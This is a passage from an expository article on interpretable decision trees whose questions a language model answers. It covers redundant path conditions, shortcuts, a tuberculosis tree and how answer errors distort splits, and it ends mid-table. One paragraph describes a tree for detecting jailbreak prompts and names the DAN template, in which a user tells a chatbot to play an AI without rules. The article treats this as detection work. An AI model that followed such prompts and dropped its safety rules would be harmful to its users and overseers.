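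In this tree, changing the last answer always changes the class, but that isn't true of all trees. The algorithm might split the kettle's leaf again, into one group with 200 returns and 2 keeps and another with 100 returns and 18 keeps. This split lowers the impurity, but both new leaves predict "returned", so the answer to the new question affects only how confident the prediction is.

Sometimes changing a single answer isn't enough to change the prediction. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) use the term contrastive explanation for a minimal set of features whose values could change the prediction while all the others stay fixed. In a question tree, the features are the answers to all the questions, including those the program didn't ask. For a review that reports a wrong size and mentions neither breakage nor a replacement,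 one contrastive explanation is the answer to Q3 alone. Another is the pair of answers to Q1 and Q2, because a yes to both leads to "kept".

All of this applies to disputes about a text that won't change. Someone who wants to know what to write differently next time faces a different problem, because one edit can change several answers. For example, deleting the sentence about a replacement kettle may also remove the only mention that the first one was broken.

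### Conditions that do no work

Suppose the shop uses a simpler tree without the question about replacements:

```
Q1  Does the review say the product is broken?
 |
 |-- yes: leaf, predicts RETURNED
 |
 |-- no:  Q3  Does it say the size is wrong?
           |-- yes: leaf, predicts RETURNED
           |-- no:  leaf, predicts KEPT
```

The path to the second "returned" leaf is "not broken, wrong size". But this tree predicts "returned" for any review that reports a wrong size, whether or not it mentions breakage. "Not broken" is on the path only because the program happened to put the breakage question first.

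A *sufficient reason* is a set of answers that guarantees the prediction whatever the other answers are, and that no longer does so if any answer is removed from the set. Izza and colleagues call it an abductive explanation. "Wrong size" is a sufficient reason by itself in the simpler tree, but not in the original tree, where a broken product of the wrong size leads to "kept" if the review mentions a replacement. In the original tree, the answer "not broken" rules out that path.

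*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) analyzes a textbook tree with the same shape as the simpler tree. The textbook tree separates crosses from circles using two numbers, and one of its three paths contains a condition it doesn't need.

To find a sufficient reason within a path, a program can remove the conditions one at a time. After each removal, it checks whether an input that meets the remaining conditions could reach a leaf with another class, and if so, it puts the condition back. In the simpler tree, it can drop "not broken" because the remaining conditions still rule out "kept", but it has to put "wrong size" back because an input could reach "kept" without it. This procedure usually took a few milliseconds in the experiments by Izza and colleagues. No condition can be removed from the resulting reason, but it may not be the shortest one. Finding the shortest is much harder (the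 problem is NP-hard).

Izza and colleagues also proved that no way of building the tree avoids the problem. Suppose a prediction is positive whenever at least one of *m* conditions holds. Whichever condition a tree tests first, a yes makes the prediction positive, and a no leaves the same problem with one condition fewer. Even the smallest possible tree therefore has a path with *m* − 1 noes followed by a single yes, and that yes alone is a sufficient reason for the prediction. If a shop accepts any of ten grounds for a return, a customer with only the last ground on the list gets an explanation with ten lines, nine of them irrelevant.

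How often this happens depends on the data and the learning algorithm. Izza and colleagues tested two tree learners on 67 public datasets. On average, 32.1% of the paths contained unnecessary conditions with one learner and 46.9% with the other. In some trees the figure was over 85%. They also list 24 example trees from textbooks and other publications, all of which have at least one such path. A program designed to find small, interpretable trees built one for tic-tac-toe that had a path with five conditions where two were enough.

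The worst cases came from deep trees. In one tree for thyroid data, a path had 40 conditions, but its sufficient reasons had only five or six. A path in a tree for a different dataset had ten conditions and 39 different sufficient reasons, each with two to four conditions, so that prediction has no single reason behind it.

These trees test columns of a table. The proofs also apply to question trees, because they depend only on the tree's structure and the possible answers. The percentages may differ for question trees, though. A typical ACT path has about three questions, so at most two can be unnecessary.

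Izza and colleagues worry that superfluous conditions could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter. That is a good argument for showing a patient or a doctor the sufficient reason first. The full path is still worth keeping because it records what the program did, and the counts are for full paths. For example, the simpler tree has a count for reviews that are "not broken, wrong size", but none for all reviews with a wrong size. To get that count, the program would also have to ask Q3 about the reviews that mention breakage.

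The method also assumes that every combination of answers is possible, but with plain-language questions, a yes to "Does the patient mention coughing up blood?" should rule out a no to "Does the patient mention a cough?" Such rules can make further conditions unnecessary, and one of the algorithms by Izza and colleagues accepts them, but someone has to write them down and the answers have to be consistent with them.

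### Reasons that are not on the path

A sufficient reason for a prediction can also include a question that is not on its path. In the original tree, the earlier review with a wrong size and no mention of breakage or a replacement reaches "returned" through Q1 and Q3, without Q2. But "no replacement mentioned, wrong size" is also enough for that prediction. If the answer to Q1 is yes, the no to Q2 leads to "returned", and if it is no, the yes to Q3 does. Q1 therefore makes no difference, although it is the first line of the explanation.

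The same thing happens in an example given by Izza and colleagues, a tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip an online article. It predicts "skip" for every long article without any further questions. For a long article by an unknown author in a follow-up thread, "follow-up thread, unknown author" is also a sufficient reason, because the tree would still predict "skip" if the article were short.

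Every sufficient reason contains at least one answer from each contrastive explanation. For the shop's review, the contrastive explanations are Q3 alone and the pair Q1 and Q2. A sufficient reason must therefore include Q3 and either Q1 or Q2, which gives the two reasons found above.

Izza and colleagues prefer to explain a path using only the conditions on it, since a reason from outside the path may not apply to other inputs that took it. That seems right for a general description of the tree. But the outside reason is more useful to a person contesting one decision, because it shows in advance that successfully disputing Q1 would not change the decision.

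### The length of an explanation

Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, cite evidence that how well people understand a tree depends strongly on the depth of its paths and the number of its leaves. By this standard, ACT's explanations are short. A path in its depth-4 tuberculosis trees has about three questions of about 80 characters each, or roughly 240 characters in total, not counting the answers. A path in its depth-4 trees for jailbreak prompts has fewer questions, 2.4 to 2.6 on average, but more text, roughly 340 to 390 characters, because each question has 142 to 150 characters.

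A tree gets shorter when each node applies a more complex test. On a small artificial dataset, Upadhya and Cohen's method needs two nodes where an ordinary tree needs six threshold tests, because each node can apply a curve to a column instead of a single threshold. A reader can see from a plot of the curve exactly which values go down each branch. A question such as "Does the review say the product is broken?" also replaces many word tests, but nobody can plot how a language model will respond to every possible review.

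### One tree or many

An ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. XGBoost, a popular program for building ensembles, builds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Grari and colleagues compared XGBoost with single trees, using word counts as input for both. The table shows the test accuracy in percent for the best setting of each, and the largest number of tests that one prediction can involve.

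| Dataset | Single tree | Tests | Ensemble of 200 trees | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 78.8 | 3 | 83.0 | 800 |
| Spam | 92.7 | 5 | 96.3 | 600 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 92.8 | 4 | 96.8 | 400 |
| Bank customers leaving | 63.2 | 5 | 56.7 | 400 |
| Film reviews | 66.8 | 3 | 76.2 | 400 |

The ensemble gains about four points over the single tree on three datasets and over nine on film reviews. It does worse than the single tree on the bank customer data, probably because it overfits, since it classified 84.5% of its training examples there correctly.

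Each of the ensemble's predictions is a sum over 200 paths, so no short list of conditions accounts for it. An ensemble of question trees that shared a pool of 40 questions would need at most 40 answers per review, so it might be affordable to run. A program could still change one answer and recompute the sum to show a customer whether a dispute was worthwhile, but the customer could no longer trace the decision by hand. Where people have a right to contest decisions, it may be reasonable to accept a loss of four points in accuracy to keep decisions traceable by hand, though more of them would then be wrong.

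### Short paths and free-form reasoning

A language model can also explain an answer without a tree by writing out its reasoning first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Grari and colleagues argue that this free-form text is hard to verify or audit, even when it is easy to read, and that a tree's explicit paths suit regulated fields such as healthcare and finance better.

There are good reasons to agree. The program forces a tree's prediction to follow from the answers, whereas a model can write a paragraph of reasoning and then give an answer that doesn't follow from it. A tree's questions also stay the same for every input, so an auditor at the shop can pull out the 400 training reviews that got a yes to Q1 and check them all against that question. Free-form reasoning may raise different considerations for each review, which would leave the auditor with no common list to check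 against. A customer can also dispute a yes or a no more easily than the general argument of a paragraph.

The answers can still be wrong, and a fixed list of questions misses whatever nobody thought to ask. If a review says, "Far too small, but it was a gift and I've lost the receipt", free-form reasoning can take the lost receipt into account, while a tree with a question about size but none about receipts predicts a return. Only trials with readers can settle whether people catch more mistakes when they read a path than when they read a paragraph of reasoning.

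Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, raise the more basic objection that being able to trace a path does not by itself make it a useful explanation. Their example is a tree that separates points above the diagonal line *y* = *x* from points below it. Each node can compare only *x* or only *y* with a fixed number, so the tree approximates the line with a staircase of many small rules. A person can follow a point through those rules and confirm the result, but no path contains the simple fact that *y* is larger than *x*. They consider the rules as uninformative to a human as the weights of a neural network.

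The same can happen with questions. Suppose customers return a product when its faults outweigh its merits. A tree that asks about one fault or merit at a time needs many paths to approximate that balance, and each path will look like an arbitrary collection of details. The question writer could instead propose "Do the complaints outweigh the praise?", which captures the idea in one node. This makes the explanation short, but it is much harder to tell whether the answer is right.

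Sheh and Monteath also distinguish between explaining how a model used the features of an input and explaining how the model came to be that way. A path provides only the first kind of explanation. From it, the customer can learn that the answer about a replacement mattered, but not why a replacement should matter. The training counts at that node give part of the reason. Among reviews that mention breakage, 75% of those that also mention a replacement came from customers who kept the product, compared with 6% of the rest.

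## What the learned questions reveal about the data and the task

A path shows how the program reached one prediction, while a whole tree summarizes the training data. The shop's owner could read the example tree as evidence that customers return products of the wrong size, and return broken products unless the seller sends a replacement. A doctor might hope to learn the signs of a disease from a tree in the same way.

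### Trees that repeat the task

Morris and colleagues' emotion tree sorts tweets into six emotions, with a prompt about love at the root and one about anger further down. Because people wrote these prompts for the task, the tree can't reveal a new sign of love or anger, only the order in which it uses the prompts.

Even the order of the questions means little. Suppose the six emotions were equally common and the answerer never made a mistake. The impurity at the root would be 1 − 6 × (1/6)² = 0.833. A question about love would produce one pure group and one group with five equal classes, whose impurity is 0.8, for a weighted average of 5/6 × 0.8 = 0.667. A question about anger would give the same result, as would one that separated any three emotions from the other three. If the program puts the love question at the root, the reason must be that the classes differ in size, that the answerer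 handles this question better than the others, or that the program had to break a tie.

Another limit is that a tree trained on this dataset shows how the tweets were labeled, which isn't always how a reader would label them. For example, one tweet is labeled sadness although its writer goes "from feeling so hopeless to so damned hopeful".

In Morris and colleagues' film-review tree, six of GPT-4's seven questions ask whether the review praises the film or some part of it, such as the storytelling, the dialogue or a performance. These questions reveal little about what makes a review positive beyond the fact that it contains praise. The search favors them because it ranks candidates by how well yes answers match "positive" labels and no answers match "negative" ones, and questions that restate the label score very well.

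The seventh question asks whether the review mentions cell phones as a significant aspect of the movie. It may come from a handful of reviews of one film. The number of reviews at that node would show whether to take the question seriously.

Grari and colleagues show an ACT tree for jailbreak prompts, which try to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. The root question is whether the text explicitly tells an AI to bypass ethical, legal or moral constraints, which is close to a definition of the class. After a yes, the next question is whether the text tells the AI, implicitly or explicitly, to override policy or safety restrictions, and almost any text that reaches this question should get another yes. Another question in the tree is more informative because it gives "I am DAN" as an example. DAN is a well-known family of jailbreak prompts in which the user tells the chatbot to play an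 AI without rules. The training data evidently contain copies of this template, so the tree may do worse on attacks that don't use it.

### Shortcuts in plain view

A question that seems to have little to do with the task may point to a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the class in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. Suppose many of the shop's customers wrote their reviews after sending the product back. "Does the review mention a refund?" might then get a yes for 45% of the returns and none of the keeps. The algorithm would put this question at the root because it would reduce impurity by 0.145, compared with 0.12 for Q1. The tree would do well on old reviews but be useless for predicting a return in advance. Anyone who read the root question could see why, whereas a neural network could rely on the word "refund" without anyone noticing.

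The abstract-screening tree of Urrutia and colleagues is a less clear-cut case. After the root question about agroecological practices and climate change, the tree checks whether the abstract contains the letters "convent". Among the training abstracts that reach this test and contain the letters, 158 belong in the literature review and 28 don't, a ratio of 5.6 to 1. (The researchers call this ratio a Gini value, but the group's Gini impurity is 0.26.) The ratio isn't due to the letters alone, because the root question has already removed some of the irrelevant abstracts.

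The association also depends on how the researchers collected the articles. They searched a database for keywords about agroecology and climate change, so "conventional" in these abstracts probably refers to farming. But the test also matches "Convention", as in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, so in a collection of policy papers it could make a quite different distinction.

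Their other tree, for incoherent answers to mathematics questions, first checks whether the answer has fewer than three words and whether it contains pronouns. Later tests cover its vowels and whether it gives evidence or reasons. Apparently many of the incoherent answers are very short or are random strings of letters, and much of the task is catching those. The tree probably wouldn't help a school find fluent answers based on a misunderstanding.

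Urrutia and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to rely on hidden correlations, and so comes closer to causal reasoning, when people choose its features. They concede that they haven't tested this rigorously and suggest trying it on a dataset with a deliberately exaggerated bias. The "convent" test gives some reason for doubt, because although an expert put those letters on the list of permitted features, the algorithm selected them only because they correlated with the label.

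ACT's published spam tree contains a shortcut that could harm people. The root question is whether the text uses promotional language. If it does, the next question is whether it has excessive exclamation points, grammatical errors or poor writing, and if so, the tree labels it spam. An honest shopkeeper who advertises in a second language could easily have their ads labeled spam. Because the question is written out, someone can object to it and remove it before the tree is used.

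In the rest of the tree, a well-written promotional text counts as spam only if it is mainly meant to get likes, comments or shares, which suggests that some of these "emails" resemble social media posts. A text without promotional language counts as spam if it is sensational or meant to make an immediate sale. Every path has at least two questions, so the printed tree isn't typical of ACT's most accurate spam trees, where most emails reach a leaf after one question.

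The word-based tree for the same data also has shortcuts, but they are harder to interpret. It labels a text as spam if "our" has enough weight, unless "announce" or "severe" does too. There is no obvious general reason why "severe" would indicate legitimate email, and the pattern may well be an accident of the 600 training texts.

### A tuberculosis tree that knows only two diseases

ACT's tuberculosis tree, with the questions shortened, looks like this:

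```
Coughing up blood or weight loss?
 |
 |-- yes: Coughing up blood with fever or intense fatigue?
 |         |-- yes: TUBERCULOSIS
 |         |-- no:  Severe pain, and shortness of breath
 |                  or unusual swelling?
 |                   |-- yes: TUBERCULOSIS
 |                   |-- no:  NOT TUBERCULOSIS
 |
 |-- no:  Fever and swollen lymph nodes?
           |-- yes: Itchy or runny nose, or itchy eyes?
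           |         |-- yes: NOT TUBERCULOSIS
           |         |-- no:  TUBERCULOSIS
           |-- no:  NOT TUBERCULOSIS
```

Grari and colleagues compared the symptoms that ACT links to tuberculosis with those on the websites of the World Health Organization and Britain's National Health Service and in a literature review.

| In both | Only in ACT | Only in the medical sources |
|---|---|---|
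| Coughing up blood, fever, weight loss, swollen lymph nodes, fatigue | Shortness of breath, severe pain | Chest pain, headache, increased sweating, loss of appetite |

The paper concludes that ACT identifies relevant symptoms. Five of its seven symptoms appear in the sources, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because fever, fatigue and weight loss occur in many serious diseases. A tree that separated lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, from hay fever could use questions about most of the same symptoms.

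All the patients in the data have either tuberculosis or allergic sinusitis, so "not tuberculosis" in this tree means allergic sinusitis. The tree only shows how to tell these two diseases apart, not how to tell tuberculosis from pneumonia or lung cancer, which can also make people cough up blood and which a doctor would have to consider. It would also label a typical case of glandular fever, with a fever, swollen lymph nodes and no itchy nose, as tuberculosis.

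Grari and colleagues suggest that some of the missing symptoms, such as loss of appetite, may not occur in the data. But both patient descriptions they print mention loss of appetite, one from a patient whose main symptom is a runny nose and the other from a patient who coughs up blood. More likely, the symptom is common in both groups and so doesn't help to separate them. A doctor may still want to ask about it. Chest pain and headache may be missing because, as the researchers also suggest, the broader phrase "severe pain" covers them.

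The word-based tree for the same patients starts by looking for sinusitis instead of tuberculosis. It first tests for the word "nose", then for "itching" or "nasal". Because there are only two possible diagnoses, recognizing sinusitis is as good as recognizing tuberculosis. Someone who saw only one of the trees would think that its main clue, coughing up blood in the ACT tree or the nose in the word-based tree, was the key to these data.

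The fine-tuned BERT model was also far more accurate than either tree, so the descriptions contain much information distinguishing the two groups that neither tree's tests capture. The patients come from a dataset based on DDXPlus, a collection of simulated patients, so how often a symptom occurs in the data depends on the simulator and is not a medical finding.

### How many patients one question catches

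ACT's question about coughing up blood, which left an impurity of 0.468, may have caught as few as 12% of the tuberculosis patients. That figure rests on three assumptions:

- The question was at the root, so that it applied to all the training patients.
- The two diseases were equally common, as they are in the balanced dataset, so the impurity before the split was 0.5.
- No patient with sinusitis got a yes.

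The impurity reduction *r* is then 0.5 − 0.468 = 0.032. With *b*, the share of sinusitis patients who got a yes, equal to 0, the formula for balanced classes simplifies to

r = a² / (2a(2 − a)) = a / (2(2 − a)).

Solving for *a*, the share of tuberculosis patients who got a yes, gives

a = 4r / (1 + 2r) = 0.128 / 1.064 = 0.12.

The split separates 36 of the 300 tuberculosis patients in the training set, or 12%. The other 264 stay in a group with all 300 sinusitis patients, and that group's impurity is 0.498, almost as high as at the start. Rounding has little effect on the 12%, since any weighted average impurity that rounds to 0.468 gives a share between 11.8% and 12.3%.

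The last assumption matters much more. The same reduction is compatible with quite different questions:

| Sinusitis patients who got a yes | Tuberculosis patients who got a yes | Share of yes answers from tuberculosis patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 100% |
| 5% | 22% | 82% |
| 10% | 30% | 75% |
| 37% | 63% | 63% |

Only the counts on each side of the split show which row applies.

Something like the third assumption must be false for the root question of the printed tree, which asks about "coughing up blood or weight loss". One leaf on the yes side of the root predicts "not tuberculosis", so at least half of the training patients there must have had sinusitis, and all of them had got a yes to the root question. It is plausible that nobody with sinusitis coughs up blood, but some of these patients may really have lost weight, or the answerer may have treated loss of appetite as weight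 loss.

### Why the root is not the most important question

People tend to read a tree from the top and assume that the root matters most. One way to check is to multiply each question's impurity reduction by the share of the training examples that reach it. In the shop's tree, the order of the questions changes with the measure:

| Question | Share of reviews | Reduction at the node | Weighted reduction | Correct predictions added |
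|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1, broken | 100% | 0.120 | 0.120 | 240 |
| Q2, replacement | 40% | 0.151 | 0.061 | 40 |
| Q3, wrong size | 60% | 0.214 | 0.128 | 110 |

Without any questions, predicting the same class for everyone gets 500 of the 1,000 right. Q3 contributes slightly more than the root when measured by weighted reduction, but the root contributes more than twice as much as Q3 when measured by correct predictions. Both measures also depend on the order of the questions.

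A question can be missing from the tree and still be as informative as one that is in it. Suppose the shop's pool also contains "Does the review say the product is faulty?", which gets a yes for 310 returns and 75 keeps, and nearly all of those reviews also get a yes to Q1. Its reduction at the root is 0.117, just below Q1's 0.120. Once Q1 has split the reviews, the question about faults adds almost no further separation, so it never appears. Its absence doesn't mean that faults don't matter, because if the answerer had said no to Q1 for four more of the returns, Q1's reduction would have fallen to 0.116 and the question about faults would have been the root instead.

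Real pools contain many such pairs. Urrutia and colleagues' pool for the abstracts has separate questions about whether the abstract "explores the connection" between agroecological practices and climate change, evaluates their impact on it, or assesses that impact. It also has four versions of a question about limitations, challenges and potential risks, which differ only in whether the verb is "address", "cover", "discuss" or "mention". Which version is chosen depends on small differences in how the language model responds to the wording.

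Near-duplicate questions are fairly harmless if a reader treats them as one topic. Interpretation is harder when very different questions, such as those about coughing up blood and an itchy nose, separate the classes about equally well. Statisticians call a set of models with nearly the same accuracy a Rashomon set. The printed tree is one member of that set, and the greedy algorithm may have picked it by a narrow margin.

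A change in the training sample can be enough to change the questions in a tree. *GPTree* reports on ten trees for predicting successful startup founders, each trained on a different three fifths of the data and tested on each of the remaining fifths. Of the founders whom a tree predicted to succeed, the share who did ranged from 19.9% to 51.4%. The threshold for predicting success and the choice of test sample also contributed to this variation. The threshold ranged from 12% to 48%, and one tree scored 42.7% on one test sample and 27.9% on another with almost the same threshold. The published comparison gives the ten trees' scores but not their questions, so it doesn't show how much the explanations changed. A topic that recurs in trees trained on different samples is a safer finding than the root question of any one tree.

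The choice of questions also depends on the model that answers them. Morris and colleagues selected prompts with one language model and had a different one answer them. The trees still did better than single prompts, so they had captured something about the task that wasn't specific to one model. But they did best when the same model was used for both steps.

### What the question writer already knew

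A language model's training data covers tuberculosis, spam and successful founders, so the questions it writes may repeat common beliefs instead of describing the data. ACT hides the name of the task to prevent this, but the model still receives the patients' descriptions. Given coughing blood, fever and weight loss together, it can probably infer the disease and write a question about swollen lymph nodes from its training alone.

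The program still selects proposed questions by how well they split the data, so a question with a large, reliable impurity reduction does describe a difference between the groups, wherever the idea came from. The writer's prior knowledge has more influence on what is missing from the tree. If the writer never proposes a question about a symptom, the program can't test whether that symptom separates the groups.

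Comparing the tree with the same models before training gives a rough measure of what the training data added. Grari and colleagues gave their four models the class names but no examples, and asked them to reason step by step and classify the texts directly. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Direct prompt | Best ACT settings | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers leaving | 49.8 | 65.2 | 15.4 |
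| Tuberculosis | 62.3 | 72.8 | 10.5 |
| Spam | 89.4 | 99.0 | 9.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 84.5 | 93.4 | 8.9 |
| Film reviews | 94.1 | 95.1 | 1.0 |

For the bank customers, the models did no better than chance before training, so the trees' accuracy above chance must come largely from the data. A tree for film reviews contains almost nothing that wasn't already in the model. The spam average is less clear because one weak model pulled it down, scoring 73.3% on the direct prompt while the other three scored between 93% and 96%. For the smallest models, part of a gain may also come from simpler questions rather than new information about the subject.

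In the startup data, 14.4% of the founders GPT-4o-mini picked without training succeeded, which is above the base rate of 9.9% but far below the trees' 37.3%. General beliefs about founders therefore helped, but most of the trees' advantage came from testing the questions on real founders and choosing the threshold.

A question's wording can also hint at where it came from. The pool for the abstracts includes a question about the "optimized timing of grass-clover ley phase removal", which ChatGPT almost certainly took from a single abstract. In the tuberculosis tree, the question about coughing up blood could have come from any medical textbook, but "swelling in unusual locations" sounds more like an attempt to summarize what these patients wrote, so it is better evidence that the question writer was using the data.

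## How wrong answers change the tree and its explanations

The language model can answer even a well-chosen question wrong. The error rate depends on the model, the question and the texts, and recent measurements range from almost 0% to almost 100%.

### Measured error rates

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), 73 people and more than 40 model configurations judged whether "they" was singular or plural in 174 Reddit passages. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the human majority vote. Only one person did better than the model, with 95.7%.

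Questions about plain facts in a medical record can be even easier. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) reports correct answers in all 25 cases about whether a patient had diabetes or hypertension. But with so few cases, a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to 13% by the Wilson method.

Average accuracy over many questions can hide poor accuracy on one of them. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) covers 21 clinical questions, and the models' mean accuracy ranged from 93.7% on the easiest to 62.8% on the hardest. On the hardest question, one model was right 4.7% of the time and another 98.7%, so whether a node works can depend on which model answers its question.

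Long texts are harder for the models. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, tested seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 567 descriptions of rituals with a median length of 653 words. Most of the questions were about whether a feature such as dancing was present. The best F1 score was only 41 out of 100, but a single expert supplied nearly all the reference answers, so some of the apparent errors may be the expert's. The models answered yes too often, especially for long texts. The odds of a correct no fell by 42% for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of text length.

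False yeses matter most for rare features. Suppose 5% of texts have some feature, and the language model answers wrongly for 10% of the texts that have it and 10% of those that don't. Then 4.5% of all texts get a true yes and 9.5% get a false one, so about two thirds of the yeses are wrong even though 90% of the answers are right.

All these figures assume that each question has a right answer. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested that assumption on 14 yes/no political science tasks. The three researchers and 13 models, the newest from April 2026, applied the same written instructions to 100 texts per task. Pairs of researchers agreed on 98.7% of texts in the negative campaigning task but only 53.3% in the emotive rhetoric task, which is no better than chance. All but the oldest model agreed with the researchers about as well as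 the researchers agreed with each other.

Some of what looks like answer error therefore comes from the question. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most of the recent models improved too. Two small, older models got worse, perhaps because the instructions were more complicated. ACT's short node questions leave little room for such definitions.

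Splitting a compound question can also help. *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) describes question trees for enforcing written rules, such as a ban on advertisements that promise to make people taller. The ban exempts claims about the growth of minors. When the researchers put the whole rule to a model as one question, it flagged 42 of 65 listings, 24 of them wrongly. When they split the rule into one question about the claim and another about the exemption, the model flagged 20 listings, 5 of them wrongly, but missed 3 of the 18 real violations.

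An older study shows how much a model's accuracy on a question depends on the choice of texts. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on 54 yes/no datasets. Average accuracy was fairly high, but on "Is the input about math research?" the models did little better than chance. The texts for which the correct answer was no came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and were full of numbers and mathematical notation, so the models answered yes to most of them. The question would probably have been easy if those texts had been recipes. Each split in a tree makes the remaining texts more alike, so a question that the model handles well at the root may be much harder three levels down.

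Benara and colleagues also trained a small model to answer all 674 of their questions at once. On ten-word fragments of stories, it agreed with the original model 88.5% of the time, though this doesn't measure how often its answers were correct. They used the answers to predict brain activity, and switching to the small model lowered the average correlation between predicted and real activity only from 0.114 to 0.111. Each prediction drew on many questions and fragments, so individual errors tended to average out. Errors don't average out this way in a tree, because one wrong answer sends the text down another branch.

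### Trees that did worse than a direct question

In *Decomposing Visual Classification*, Elmansoury, Mesabah and colleagues (2025) measured how wrong answers affect a whole tree, using images instead of text. Language models wrote a question tree for each set of images from general knowledge of the classes, and a person corrected it. The tree for 43 kinds of German traffic sign had 65 nodes and a depth of up to 16. The tree for CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, had 19 nodes and a depth of 5. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, answered each question on an image's path through the tree. Some questions, such as the one about a sign's shape, had more than two possible answers.

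For comparison, the same model classified each image directly by choosing from a list of all the classes. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Images | Model | Direct question | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | GPT-4o | 66.0 | 50.1 |
| Traffic signs | Qwen-VL Max | 39.9 | 22.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | GPT-4o | 87.9 | 76.0 |
| Everyday objects | GPT-4o | 69.3 | 44.8 |
| Everyday objects | Qwen-VL Max | 71.0 | 38.8 |
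| Handwritten digits | GPT-4o | 91.5 | 34.6 |
| Handwritten digits | Qwen-VL Max | 94.4 | 29.3 |

These models are outdated, but the gap between the two columns is still striking because the same model produced both. A lack of information about the classes doesn't explain the gap. When GPT-4o was given the name of a traffic sign, it correctly answered 98.2% of the questions on that sign's path. For example, it could identify a 20 km/h sign as round, red and white, with a number on it. When it wasn't given the name, it often answered incorrectly.

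Errors add up quickly on a long path. If each answer is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all 16 answers on a 16-question path are right only 44% of the time. The trees also had only one leaf for each class in CIFAR-10, since 19 nodes with two branches at each question make nine questions and ten leaves, so any wrong answer on the path leads to a wrong class.

Elmansoury and colleagues found that mistakes on early questions, such as whether a sign contains a number, were disproportionately harmful. The model answered questions about meaning, such as which action a sign prohibits, less accurately than questions about shapes. Adding the earlier questions and answers to each prompt mostly made the results worse.

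Some failures occurred even though the model answered correctly. The traffic-sign tree asked "Pedestrian?" before "Pedestrian with child?", so a correct yes to the first question sent every sign showing a child to the general pedestrian class. The verbalizer could also have caused failures, because it took the first listed answer that appeared in the model's output. It would have read "not a triangle but a circle" as a triangle.

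Nobody had fitted these trees to the models' actual answers. Gao and colleagues did so for ShARC, a benchmark in which a program decides whether a written rule applies to a user. Their tree was right in 67.7% of cases and used about three questions per case, while the same model scored 68.2% when it made the final decision directly. The two studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but one plausible reason for the contrast is that a learning algorithm tends to leave out questions the model answers badly, while a tree written from general knowledge keeps them.

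A fitted tree depends on the model that answers its questions. Gao and colleagues took a ShARC tree fitted to one model's answers and had another model answer its questions, and accuracy was only 47.9%. A new tree fitted to the second model's answers, with a pool of just 12 questions, reached 64.4%. The two models could answer the same question very differently: on one, the first said yes to 199 of 5,243 cases and the second to 2,156. Anyone who switches to a better model should therefore retrain the tree, or at least recount the cases at each leaf, because the old counts are based on the old model's answers.

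### How random errors lower a question's score

The simplest kind of error is a random flip. Suppose the answerer reverses a share *e* of the correct answers, regardless of the class and of whether the correct answer is yes or no. If a share *a* of the returns deserve a yes, the share that gets one is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

The same holds for the keeps, with *b* in place of *a*. Subtracting one expression from the other cancels the first *e*, so the gap between the classes shrinks from a − b to (1 − 2e)(a − b). With 10% errors the gap is 80% of its true size, and with 50% errors it disappears.

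Suppose the true rates for Q1 are 64% of returns and 16% of keeps. With 10% errors, the observed rates are 61.2% and 22.8%, and the formula for balanced classes gives

reduction = 0.384² / (2 × 0.84 × 1.16) = 0.076,

compared with 0.12 for perfect answers. More training data wouldn't help, because the program would only measure the 0.076 more precisely.

The loss is much greater for a rare sign. The table compares Q1 with a symptom that 12% of the tuberculosis patients and none of the sinusitis patients have.

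| Share of wrong answers | Reduction from Q1 | Reduction from the rare symptom |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.120 | 0.032 |
| 2% | 0.110 | 0.023 |
| 5% | 0.096 | 0.016 |
| 10% | 0.076 | 0.009 |
| 20% | 0.042 | 0.004 |

When 5% of answers are wrong, Q1 loses a fifth of its value and the question about the rare symptom loses half. Among 300 tuberculosis patients and 300 sinusitis patients, 36 of those with tuberculosis have the symptom. When 10% of answers are wrong, the model answers yes for about 32 of them, but also for 26 other tuberculosis patients and 30 sinusitis patients, so an almost certain sign of tuberculosis looks like a weak one.

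A useful question can therefore lose its place to a less useful one. Suppose 60% of the returns and 20% of the keeps mention contacting the seller. With perfect answers, a question about this would reduce impurity by 0.083, much less than Q1 would. But if the answerer gets it wrong only 1% of the time, it still reduces impurity by 0.080, more than the 0.076 for Q1 with 10% errors. The algorithm puts contact with the seller at the root because the answerer is better at detecting it, and the shop's owner may wrongly conclude that it matters more than breakage.

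The formula can also be used to estimate the true rates from the model's answers. In the example tree, the model answered yes to Q1 for 64% of the returns and 16% of the keeps. If 10% of those answers were wrong, the true rates would be (0.64 − 0.1)/0.8 = 67.5% and (0.16 − 0.1)/0.8 = 7.5%. Only about 38 of the 500 customers who kept the product would have written that it was broken. About 46 of the 80 yeses in that group would be false, compared with about 16 of the 320 yeses among the returns. The error rate is 10% in both classes, but false yeses make up a much larger share of the yeses in the class where true yeses are rare.

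Random errors can only lower a question's expected score, but errors that are more common in one class than the other can raise it, which makes them more dangerous for a reader.

### Right predictions with false reasons

Consider a review that reads, "Runs two sizes too small. Lovely fabric, though." The customer returned the product. The correct answers are no to Q1 (broken), no to Q2 (replacement sent) and yes to Q3 (wrong size). If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, there are four possible outcomes:

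| Path | Probability | Prediction | Is the path true? |
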